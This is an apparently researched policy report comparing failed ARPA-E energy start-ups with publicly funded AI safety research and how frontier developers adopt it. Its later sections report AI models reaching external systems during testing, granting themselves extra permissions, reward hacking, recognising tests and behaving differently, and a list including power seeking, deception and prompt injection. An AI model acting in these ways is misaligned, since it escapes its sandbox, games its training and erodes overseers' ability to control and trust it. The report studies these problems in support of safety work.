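ARPA-E's money for Ambri's technology went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ARPA-E's *Electroville* (2012), a project summary, records a $6.9 million award to a team led by Donald Sadoway between January 2010 and January 2013, with the start-up that became Ambri as a partner. The team built a battery from two liquid metals with molten salt between them. The three liquids have different densities and don't mix, so they settle into layers, and the battery needs no solid separator. The team expected this to make very large batteries cheap.

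Ambri intended its batteries for electricity grids that needed to store wind and solar power. In 2012 Khosla Ventures, Bill Gates and the oil company Total invested $15 million in the company. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Liquid Inspiration* later presented Ambri as an example of an ARPA-E project that attracted private money. But turning the laboratory battery into a product took longer than planned. *Battery startup Ambri lays off staff, pushes back commercial sales* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reported that the company had cut a quarter of its staff and postponed its first sales.

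Investors came back to Ambri in 2021 with $144 million, in a round led by Reliance New Energy Solar, part of an Indian conglomerate, and the investment firm Paulson & Co. Ambri planned a factory in Massachusetts and another in India. In 2023 it tried to raise $300 million, but the lead investor pulled out at the last minute, according to Latitude Media. Ambri then asked its existing investors for a $50 million bridge loan, but Reliance declined to take part.

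That left the loan about $8 million short, according to ElevenFlo, which summarises bankruptcy cases. Ambri filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 with about $2 million in cash. It had raised roughly $211 million, though published totals differ, and after 14 years it had no revenue. The company told ESS News that customer demand was strong. Its lenders bought the business that summer and promised a fresh start, but the company later shut down and auctioned its equipment, the Worcester Business Journal reported.

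### Envia Systems

Envia's battery failed for technical reasons. ARPA-E gave the company $4 million over two years to develop a lithium-ion cell that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram. *High Energy Density Lithium Batteries* (Lopez and Sinkula, 2019), Envia's report to the California Energy Commission, another of its funders, puts that at almost twice as much as laptop batteries on the market and three times as much as car batteries.

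In February 2012 Envia announced that it had reached the target. In tests sponsored by ARPA-E, a US Navy laboratory had measured the cell's energy density at 378 to 418 watt-hours per kilogram, depending on the discharge rate (Automotive Fleet, 2012). General Motors (GM), whose venture arm had already invested in Envia, wanted the cell for an electric car with a 200-mile range. Late that year GM agreed to a deal that Quartz valued at tens and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars.

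GM then could not reproduce the result. In another test, the cell hit its target at first but had lost half its performance by 400 charges, Green Car Reports wrote. A driver who charges twice a week would reach that point in less than four years. GM cancelled the contract in the summer of 2013.

Envia's former chief executive sued, alleging fraud and theft of intellectual property. According to Green Car Reports, he had found that the anode material in the record cell came from a Japanese supplier and that Envia had passed it off as its own. He later dropped the suit (Quartz, *A fraud suit against a once-celebrated Silicon Valley battery startup is abruptly dropped*), so no trial tested his claims. GM seems to have cared more about how long the battery lasted than about who made the material. Envia survived losing the contract and won new government grants to try again.

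### Ogin

Ogin, originally called FloDesign Wind Turbine, put a ring-shaped shroud around its turbine's blades to draw in more air. ARPA-E's *Mixer-Ejector Wind Turbine* (2012) records an award of $8.3 million for 2010 to 2012. According to the agency, the design could deliver 300 per cent more power than existing turbines with the same rotor diameter. Ogin was supposed to take the design from TRL 5 to TRL 8, which is unusually far for ARPA-E, and to sell turbines of about 100 kilowatts for places where earlier models weren't practical.

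Wind-Works' *Power Performance Test on the Ogin 2.2 Ducted Wind Turbine Prototype* reports that the prototype reached its rated 150 kilowatts and captured up to 48 per cent of the energy in the wind. Wind-Works considered that exceptional, though the best large conventional turbines do about as well. The 300 per cent claim compared turbines by rotor size alone, so it left out the shroud, which adds to the work of building the turbine, lifting it onto a tower and keeping it up in a storm.

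Ogin's investors included the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, New Zealand's public pension fund, and investment authorities from Alberta and Abu Dhabi. Its test turbines were taken down in mid-2016, and the three public funds wrote off their stakes the following spring. Public accounts don't explain exactly why investors stopped funding Ogin, but the most likely reason is that its turbine was never a better buy than an ordinary one. Wagman (2017), in *Shrouded Wind Turbine Technology Is Acquired by Halo Energy*, put the cost of developing the design at more than $150 million over ten years. Halo planned to use it in turbines of less than 10 kilowatts, for sites such as telecommunications towers.

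### Makani

Makani wanted to build a wind turbine that flew on a tether instead of standing on a tower. Its machine was a rigid wing with propellers that lifted it into the air. While the wing circled in the wind, the propellers worked as small turbines and sent electricity down the tether. Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker* database lists $6 million from ARPA-E to the company. According to ARPA-E's *Airborne Wind Turbine*, Makani had already flown a 20-kilowatt prototype that launched and landed by itself, and it planned a 600-kilowatt version.

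Google bought Makani in 2013 and put it in X, its laboratory for long-shot projects. Makani came to see deep water as its best market, because its airborne wind turbines, or kites, could do without most of the steel in a conventional floating turbine. A floating offshore turbine typically needs at least 800 tons of material per megawatt, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Airborne Wind Energy Company Closes Shop, Opens Patents*. Shell, which could have used the kites at sea, became an investor. In 2019 Makani flew a kite from a floating platform, which X described as the first offshore flight of an airborne wind turbine.

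In February 2020, Alphabet, Google's parent company, withdrew from Makani, which was developing power-generating kites. Space Daily's *Alphabet cuts cord on power-generating kite business* (2020) quotes Makani's chief executive, Fort Felker, as writing that the route to market was "longer and riskier than hoped" despite strong technical progress. Alphabet also noted in North American Clean Energy's *News from Alphabet re Makani Airborne Wind* that ordinary wind and solar power had become dramatically cheaper while Makani was developing its kites.

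### What caused the failures

The table gives the most likely main cause for each company. The last column covers the two kinds of help ARPA-E can offer, T2M advice and further grants.

| Company | ARPA-E money | Main cause | What else went wrong | Could advice or bridge money have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natron | $23.9 million | Nobody would finance the large factory | Orders waited on certification | Possibly both |
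| Ambri | $6.9 million, to MIT | The lead investor withdrew | No revenue after 14 years | Money might have bought time |
| Envia | $4 million | The cell wore out too quickly | GM cancelled its contract | Advice, if it led to earlier testing |
| Ogin | $8.3 million | Conventional turbines were probably better value | Its investors gave up | Advice, perhaps |
| Makani | $6 million | Other wind and solar power got cheaper | Alphabet withdrew | Probably not |

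In four of the five cases, a major investor or customer withdrew, but this was often more a result of the failure than its cause. GM left Envia because the cell wore out. Alphabet left Makani partly because Makani's competitors had become so cheap. Ambri is harder to classify because the lead investor's reasons aren't public.

Makani and Ogin are bad examples of the valley of death, because both raised plenty of private money after their grants. Alphabet could have funded Makani for decades. Ogin's investors included the kinds of pension and sovereign wealth funds that Gaddy and colleagues hoped would supply patient capital for clean energy, and those funds lost their investment too. A public bridge grant would have done little but increase the losses.

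Natron is the company that more money would most plausibly have helped. If certification really was the only obstacle to $25 million in sales, a loan of about that size might have kept the Michigan factory open, though it would not have paid for the one in North Carolina. Ambri was only $8 million short of its bridge loan, but it would still have needed roughly $300 million for its manufacturing plans. Reliance had invested in Ambri and planned a factory with it, so its refusal should have worried any public lender asked to fill the gap.

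Advice would have been most useful to Envia. ARPA-E's requirements for the battery programme covered cycle life and a calendar life of ten years, but Envia became famous for its energy density result. An adviser who had asked a carmaker what it needed might have insisted on testing the battery over several hundred charges before anyone announced a record. However, the T2M advisers only started in about 2011, when Envia's project was well under way. Natron should have had advice, because SCALEUP teams have their own adviser, and finding out which certificate customers require is a basic part of the adviser's job. There is no public information on whether anyone raised the certificate requirement early enough.

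### What early customers gave Fervo and Form Energy

Fervo Energy, which had ARPA-E support as early as 2019, drills deep wells to generate electricity from the heat of the rock. In 2021 Google agreed to buy power from its first project, in Nevada. Because the project was small, Fervo could show that its wells worked without first raising money for a large plant. The agreement gave Fervo a source of revenue and showed later investors that a large company was willing to rely on the technology. Google has since agreed to buy more of Fervo's power for data centres in Nevada.

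Form Energy makes batteries that store electricity for several days by rusting iron and then reversing the process. Its first announced customer was Great River Energy, a Minnesota power cooperative that agreed to a pilot project in 2020. A utility like this can supply a connection to a working grid and several years of operating data, which the four chemists in the earlier example would want from their substation trial.

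Early customers only partly explain why Fervo did better, since GM had signed a contract with Envia and Natron had orders. Fervo's wells also performed as promised. Falling solar prices hurt Fervo less than Makani because Google wanted carbon-free power at all hours, which solar and wind can't provide by themselves. Makani was trying to sell roughly the same product as its cheaper competitors.

This comparison is of limited value because Fervo and Form were included for succeeding and the other five for failing. The list of successes may also change. Natron shut down fifteen months after the Department of Energy praised it in June 2024. The department had named two other companies alongside Natron, including LongPath, a methane-monitoring company to which its loan office had conditionally offered $189 million.

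### How many ARPA-E companies survive

ARPA-E doesn't seem to publish an overall survival rate for the companies it has backed. The Association of American Universities counts 173 companies that came out of ARPA-E projects and 36 exits, but these figures don't give a survival rate, because a company can be healthy without an exit and a failing one can be sold cheaply. Some of the 36 may also have existed before they won an award, in which case they wouldn't be among the 173.

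The best available evidence is still the comparison by Goldstein and colleagues, which found that ARPA-E's 2010 start-ups were not significantly more likely than the others to survive through 2019. They concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the valley of death for its companies within 10 to 15 years of their founding. ARPA-E's companies may have had riskier plans than the others, so the result doesn't show that the agency chose badly.

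### The case for having failures

The five companies together received about $49 million, a little over 1 per cent of the money ARPA-E has awarded. If ARPA-E had no failures, it would probably be funding work that industry would have paid for anyway. Schick, who worked on the National Academies' 2017 review, told Inside Climate News, "It's not a failure when you stop when you learn it can't be done." He thought it was a failure to keep going after that.

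ARPA-E does fairly well by that standard. Its project with Ogin was due to end in 2012 and its project at MIT in January 2013, and private investors continued to fund the work for years afterwards. Former officials and the 2020 study's lead author told Physics Today that the agency was doing its job, and that other public programmes and market incentives were needed to attract investors who would take its technologies to market. This defence is weaker for Natron, because ARPA-E later gave the company a much larger award specifically to help it manufacture, and the factory that award paid for ran for little more than a year.

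Supporters also argue that a failed company leaves behind trained people, patents and data. When Makani closed, for example, it opened its patents to others and published a free 1,180-page account of its work. X's *Sharing Makani with the World* presents the collection as a record of 13 years of designing, building and testing. Other teams can read how Makani tackled problems with aerodynamics, motors and control, and may avoid repeating some expensive mistakes. It is less clear how many people have used the collection.

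Most failed start-ups can't afford to do this. Alphabet had the staff to prepare the documents and didn't urgently need to sell the patents. Ogin sold its design to Halo, Ambri's assets went to its lenders, and Natron planned to sell its assets. A sale may allow work on the technology to continue, but the buyer has good reason to keep the test results private.

The public record therefore depends a good deal on ARPA-E, which can publish what it learned even when a company can't afford to or doesn't want to. The National Academies' 2026 committee called for better reporting on missed milestones and, according to Lowry, argued that this would send useful signals to markets as well as researchers. A useful account of Envia would have included a chart of how much energy the cell still held after each hundred charges, next to the record it set when new. An account of Natron could give the date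 the company first applied for the certificate its customers wanted, and what the wait cost.

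## What publicly funded AI safety research produces and where it would be used

An ARPA-E project usually ends with a prototype that someone has to pay to manufacture, while a publicly funded AI safety project usually ends with a paper, some code or a set of tests that other people can copy for almost nothing. These results don't require a $200 million factory, but someone still has to adopt them. Some safety techniques work only if a company changes how it trains its models, and very few companies train the most capable ones.

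### How companies make and release a model

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers train the model by running it on huge amounts of data while an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The company that trained the model then sells access to it on its own servers, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run it. Many models now work as *agents*, meaning software around the model lets it take a series of actions, such as editing files or sending emails.

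Frontier developers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight leading American frontier developers attended a workshop in January 2026, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers seeking funding from the AI Forge programme.

*Assurance* is the testing, auditing and certification that give outsiders reason to trust a system. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring automated logical proofs and explanations that people can follow.

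### What the research produces

One possible output is a new training method. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A developer might then estimate how likely a training run is to go wrong, and perhaps steer it. The team still has to show that the method works at a meaningful scale and that better prediction gives any practical control.

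*Interpretability* research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. A researcher might notice that one internal signal is strong whenever a model gives a false answer, but this is only a correlation. If turning the signal down makes the answers true, the signal probably helps to cause the false ones. DARPA wants more causal evidence like this, because correlations are of limited use for fixing faults.

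A test suite is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One might give an agent 200 office tasks and count how often it opens files it has no permission to read. DARPA warns that current test results don't credibly predict real-world performance, partly because a capable agent can learn to recognise a test and behave differently.

Verification tools are used to try to prove something about every case within stated limits. Testing a steering network on 10,000 road images shows how it handled those images, while a proof could cover every image within a certain range of brightness, but none outside it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, supports a project on such tools for self-driving vehicles. The project will test them on small-scale autonomous cars, and one of its aims is to reduce the computation they need, since proofs about large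 networks require a lot of it.

Security measures limit the damage a model can do or suffer. A *sandbox* restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. A hospital could let an agent change appointments but stop it from sending patient records elsewhere. Checking every action beforehand would slow the agent, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the others afterwards.

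### Where each technique has to go

Who can adopt a technique depends mostly on where it has to be installed.

| Place of use | Examples | Who could adopt it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a training run | A new optimiser, different training data | The company training the model | Training code, data and computing power |
| Around a deployed model | A sandbox, a monitor, limits on an agent's tools | The developer, or an organisation running the agent | Control of the surrounding software, and sometimes the weights |
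| With an outside tester | A test suite, a tool for tracing failures | A government institute, an auditor or an academic | At least the ability to query the model, and often an early version |

The Stanford optimiser would have perhaps eight potential American users at the frontier, judging by DARPA's guest list, whereas a battery company can try to sell to hundreds of utilities. Academics can test the optimiser on small models, or retrain a model whose weights are public, but a frontier developer would still want to know whether it works on a much larger model. If the method fails halfway through a training run, the developer loses the time and computing power it has spent.

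More organisations could adopt a sandbox, because a hospital or bank that runs an agent can often install one without access to the model's weights. DARPA lists several ways to correct an agent while it is working, and these can require quite different access. For example, a bank could remove one of the agent's tools without outside help, but adjusting the model's internal signals generally requires access to its weights.

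Interpretability tools can be used in any of the three places. A developer could use one to inspect a model during training or to monitor it after release, and an auditor could use the same tool if the developer granted enough access. Without that access, the auditor would have to work from the model's inputs and outputs. DARPA proposes this approach, called *black-box* testing, for tracing failures that appear only after a long series of interactions.

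Outside testers may need more access to a model than ordinary customers get. A model that refuses to answer questions about making a weapon may still contain the information, so a tester needs a version without the refusals to find out what it can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI gets this access through agreements with the companies, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

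The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Executive Gov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains. Some of the centre's staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, which has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Even an excellent test would reassure outsiders less if they didn't trust the people running it.

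### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. *Alignment* research studies how to make AI follow human intentions and remain under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The average is about £450,000 per project. *The Alignment Project* (UK government) gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund also offers computing power and expert advice.

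OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told Computer Weekly that the money complemented the company's own alignment work and that independent teams needed to test different approaches. A developer that has paid for research is more likely to hear about the results. But contributing doesn't commit OpenAI to use any of them, just as a letter of intent doesn't commit a SCALEUP partner to buy a battery.

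UK AISI judged applications partly on "actionability", and its staff helped the 101 shortlisted teams sharpen their theory of change, an account of how the research would lead to the intended result. This is the project's closest equivalent to an ARPA-E team's T2M plan. AISI gave this help before making the awards, whereas T2M advisers keep working with a team until its project ends. AISI describes its goal as faster progress in alignment research, and it set no target in its grant announcement for how many techniques developers should adopt.

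### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, planned a different way to put its research into use. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to Longterm Wiki, which took the figure from ARIA's website in March 2026. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world and ARIA's planned proof-checking software to reduce the risks of other AI agents. For example, an agent managing an electricity grid might propose switching off a line. The gatekeeper would allow this only if there was a proof that, according to the model of the grid, no other line would overload.

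ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications companies among the intended users, so ARIA was looking for customers well beyond the frontier developers. Its fairly practical standard for success was to show that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field.

ARIA had sought a single team to lead the machine-learning part until the end of 2027, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). In late 2025 it turned away from that part and expanded the work on mathematical tools. It has since moved the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. That may be sensible in such a fast-moving field, but the people who would have used the gatekeeper in a clinical trial don't defend computer networks, so ARIA has to find new adopters.

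In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's director, sets out ARIA's three-part test for its programmes in general. The work should change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. The last condition resembles ARPA-E's duty to avoid work that industry would do anyway.

ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, which invited applications for the machine-learning work, asked for technical milestones and short quarterly reports on progress and cost. ARPA-E also rates its teams' commercial progress every quarter. ARIA has separately launched a £100 million call for up to ten "Activation Partners", which may become its closest equivalent to ARPA-E's T2M. It isn't clear whether any of the partners will work on Safeguarded AI.

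### DARPA and the National Science Foundation

DARPA and NSF started AI Forge with CAISI in June 2026 to fund university research on interpretability, AI control and resistance to deliberate attack. It is a $40 million initiative, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. Projects last 12 months, and the first round capped each at $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing. At that cap, $40 million would fund about 26 projects.

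DARPA chose problems that it thinks companies neglect because they offer no immediate commercial payoff, and it wants to reduce the risk enough for frontier developers to invest. ARPA-E reasons in much the same way about energy. *AI Forge*, DARPA's web page on the programme, adds the hypothesis that such research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. If DARPA measured success by developers' investment, it would struggle, as ARPA-E does, to tell whether anyone used the results.

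AI Forge has some plans for getting its results used. Frontier developers helped define the problems, and each team must demonstrate its results to a governing council at the end. DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) asked universities for evidence that others had adopted their earlier work, for instance through a patent licence or an established military programme. GovSignals, the firm that runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that teams should also release their results under permissive open-source licences. In August that page listed 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, but no AI companies. The programme had no active projects or published results yet.

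DARPA plans to revise its list of problems every six months, so the priorities could change twice during a one-year project. The first list had 15 problems. The second has nine, and it treats assurance as a separate field, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Frequent revision should keep the programme relevant, but a team may finish its work after DARPA has moved on to other problems.

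Another DARPA programme, SABER, has a more obvious customer in the Pentagon. Under it, BAE Systems will look for weaknesses in AI-controlled ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to Keller's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. If BAE finds a way to fool a vehicle's AI, the Pentagon has a direct interest in fixing the problem before sending the vehicle into combat.

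NSF's own AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, was further from any customer. Its stated objective was foundational research that would lead to safe systems. In June 2024 it announced $10.9 million for 11 projects (Cooper 2024). Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme. NSF has since archived the call for proposals. More recently, NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes a broader aim of putting new knowledge "into the hands of the American enterprise".

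None of these British or American programmes seems to have staff like ARPA-E's T2M advisers. Free code makes it easier to find users, but someone still has to look for them. An adviser to the Stanford team could ask a developer now how much extra training time it would accept for a more predictable model. If the developer would accept 2 per cent and the optimiser added 30 per cent, the researchers would know to work next on reducing the added time.

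### What would count as adoption

Suppose a university team writes a program that detects when an agent tries to exceed its permissions. The most obvious way to adopt it is for an AI developer to run it alongside every agent it sells. The developer could also run the program during testing and hold back any model that sets off more than a certain number of alarms. An outside evaluator, such as CAISI, could use the program when judging whether a model is dangerous.

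A technique can be used in an evaluation, a release rule or a released model without being used in the other two. An evaluator might rely on the program and find a serious problem, but the developer could still release the model. A release rule has a more direct effect, provided the company would actually delay a profitable product. Even running the program in a released model may have little effect if nobody reads its alarms.

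Some kinds of adoption are also harder for a funder to see. Evaluators can name the tests they used when they publish results, but a developer might use the Stanford optimiser for years without telling anyone, and AISI would then underestimate what its grant had achieved. Counting downloads wouldn't solve this, because a student who tries the code once adds as much to the total as a frontier developer that trains its main model with it.

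Public funders have the most control over adoption when the adopters are evaluators, because governments employ some of them. AISI can fund a test and then use it in its own work without first finding an investor. This is closer to DARPA's position, with the Pentagon as a customer, than to ARPA-E's. But if AISI funds a new optimiser, it has to persuade a company to use it, as ARPA-E does with a new battery.

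## The view that frontier developers will adopt good techniques themselves

A frontier developer may need much less persuading to adopt a new technique than an electric utility does. If a university team publishes a training method that makes models more honest, a developer can try it on a small model within days and, if it works, use it in the next large training run. On this view, public funders should pay for good research and publish it, and the few companies that can use it will adopt it out of self-interest.

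### What developers stand to lose

Failures are expensive for the company that trained the model. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The delay probably cost OpenAI money, so it had a commercial reason to want a better sandbox.

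Developers can also act quickly once they see a problem. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview inside the company before a small group of customers got access, and saw it take worrying actions to get around obstacles. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company then added several exercises to the same model's training that penalised it for actions such as giving itself extra permissions. By contrast, a battery company that hears about a fault from its first customer may have to rebuild part of a production line.

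Some of developers' current safety practices began as an outsider's idea. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a *frontier safety policy*, a company's own rules for keeping the risks of its models acceptable. Anthropic released the first one that September. METR counted twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic has said that more than 16 companies committed to such plans before the 2025 Paris AI summit. These counts are a rough guide to how many companies might use a frontier safety technique, though some of these companies may not train models at the frontier.

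Anthropic has also promised a risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 divides the argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe into separate claims, with evidence for each. It resembles a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, so at least one outside group has checked the reasoning.

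These commitments are at least partly voluntary. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes the practices it follows to meet its legal duties from internal ones that go further. But a company can revise its own rules, as OpenAI was doing in August, and outsiders have little say in whether the new version is stricter or looser.

### From a paper to a named model

A company can care a great deal about safety and still ignore techniques invented elsewhere. Finding out whether it uses a technique requires tracing that technique to a particular model. A citation in a company's paper shows only that someone there had heard of the technique. Documented use means the company has stated that it used the technique to train or test a named model.

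*Inoculation prompting* meets that standard. Suppose a company trains a model on programming exercises, and some of the example answers cheat by working only for the one test provided. The model may learn to cheat too, which is a form of *reward hacking*, or earning a high score without doing what the user wanted. With inoculation prompting, the company adds an instruction to each exercise telling the model to cheat. The model then learns that cheating is something it does when told to. Once the company removes the instruction, the model cheats much less.

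Two teams published the idea in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish to the training data, the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. Their team included researchers at University College London, the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk and UK AISI, so some public money probably went into the work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating in code, flattery and other faults. Two members of this second team worked at Anthropic.

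Anthropic's researchers soon tried inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. By February 2026, about four months after the two papers appeared, the company had reported using it in its "highest-risk settings" while training Claude Opus 4.6. In April it described the method as a backup measure in training Mythos Preview.

The case is weaker than the dates suggest, because the idea was partly Anthropic's own from the start. The method was also unusually easy to adopt, since it needs no extra data and no change to the training algorithm, while the Stanford optimiser would replace that algorithm. And a technique can spread quickly without working very well. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the method protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The method also interfered with Anthropic's training monitor, another safeguard. When the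 company tested the monitor on known reward hacks, it missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the cheating as allowed.

It is harder to say whether developers have adopted a second idea, removing dangerous material from a model's pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a safeguard that users of open-weight models would find hard to undo. No public document seems to link the paper to a named frontier model. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi attributes the model's weakness at cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic "avoiding relevant training". That might mean filtering the pretraining data or leaving out certain exercises later in training. Even if Anthropic did filter the data, it could have had the idea independently.

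A developer can also accept a practice and then fail to follow it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the program that assigns rewards in training has access to this text, a model may learn to write reasoning that earns higher rewards, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore avoids training on it. Yet a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward program in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood, a safety research organisation, thinks Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding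 the earlier error.

### What happens when there are five buyers

Inoculation prompting can be as simple as adding a sentence to the training data. Other techniques cost far more to develop, and for those, the small number of frontier developers is a problem.

Suppose a technique costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers, perhaps because it prevents delays like OpenAI's. Its total value is $20 million, twice its cost. But each developer could have its own engineers copy the idea for $1.5 million, so none will pay more than that. The inventor can therefore earn at most $7.5 million, so no investor will put up the $10 million. No single developer will fund the work either, because the technique is worth only $4 million to each.

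More generally, if N developers each value a technique at v and can copy it for c, they will pay at most N × min(v, c) in total. The limit in this example rises to $12 million with eight buyers, the number of developers at DARPA's workshop, and to $18 million with METR's twelve if the smaller companies value the technique as highly as the large ones. That would cover the cost but fall far short of the return a venture fund looks for. A company selling a $1.5 million product to 200 utilities could hope for $300 million.

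The five developers could split the cost, each paying $2 million for something worth $4 million to it. But a developer that didn't contribute and copied the result would pay only $1.5 million, so each has a reason to leave the funding to the others. Companies sometimes share costs anyway, as OpenAI did when it contributed to UK AISI's Alignment Project.

A government grant avoids this problem. If the public pays the $10 million and publishes the result, and each developer spends $1.5 million to implement it, the total cost is $17.5 million for $20 million of value. Each developer gains $2.5 million by adopting it, so nobody has to force them. This is the best economic argument for funding the research and relying on developers to use it.

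So far the example has counted only benefits to developers. Suppose instead that a technique costs $1.5 million to install and is worth $1 million to each of the five, but would also spare other people $10 million in damage from hacked computers each time a developer installed it. Five installations would cost $7.5 million and bring $55 million in benefits. But each developer would lose $500,000 by installing it, so none would do so, even if the government gave the research away. Grants for more research wouldn't change that, and supporters of regulation argue that the state should create the demand.

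Voluntary adoption therefore works better when more of the damage from a failure falls on the developer. OpenAI bore the cost of its paused training run. If a customer's agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear much of the loss, unless a court or a contract makes the developer cover it.

### Secrecy, speed and access

Sceptics doubt that developers will adopt even the techniques that would pay for themselves, and the first reason they give is secrecy. Anthropic removed passages from both of its risk reports, some of them for commercial reasons. The company says that an internal review team has read the full text and that some outside reviewers will too. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the missing passages conceal a weak argument. But it doesn't help a university team find out how well its method worked in a frontier model and what to fix next, whereas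 a battery firm can at least ask the utility for the test data.

A company in a close race may also skip a technique that slows its training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It judged them tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones. It also admitted that it hadn't known how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's outline of the company's report from August 2026, lists more lapses, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These documents show that a developer with strong reasons to be careful can still be careless, but they don't show that haste caused the errors, and a slower company might have made them too.

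Some developers answer the worry about racing by asking for rules that bind everyone. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that no company could meet the challenge alone and called for mandatory national safety requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous ones, The Decoder reported. The companies may have other motives, since a rule can burden their rivals more than them. But their position is hard to reconcile with the claim that voluntary adoption is enough.

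Developers may also prefer their own methods. When Anthropic described its use of inoculation prompting in Opus 4.6, it credited its own study of reward hacking. This preference is reasonable, because an in-house team knows the training system and can test a method on the model it is meant for. But people who work on the same system may miss the same problems. In September Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of the severe misalignment behind a series of cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. Nobody knows whether an outside team would have thought of that exercise earlier.

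Outsiders also struggle to show that a technique works at the frontier. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on fairly small models with public weights. They trained only on example answers and left reinforcement learning for later. Tan and colleagues got closer because OpenAI sells a service that let them train GPT-4.1 on their own data. Neither paper could show what the method would do in a full production run, so Anthropic had to find that out itself. This was like a company funding the pilot line for an ARPA-E technology. A developer will run such a test more readily for a sentence in a prompt than for a new optimiser.

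### Anthropic's automated researchers

A developer that finds outside research slow or hard to use might use its own models to do the work. In August 2026 Anthropic released a study of *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. In the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents worked on ten failures, one at a time.

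| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately "knows" to be false |
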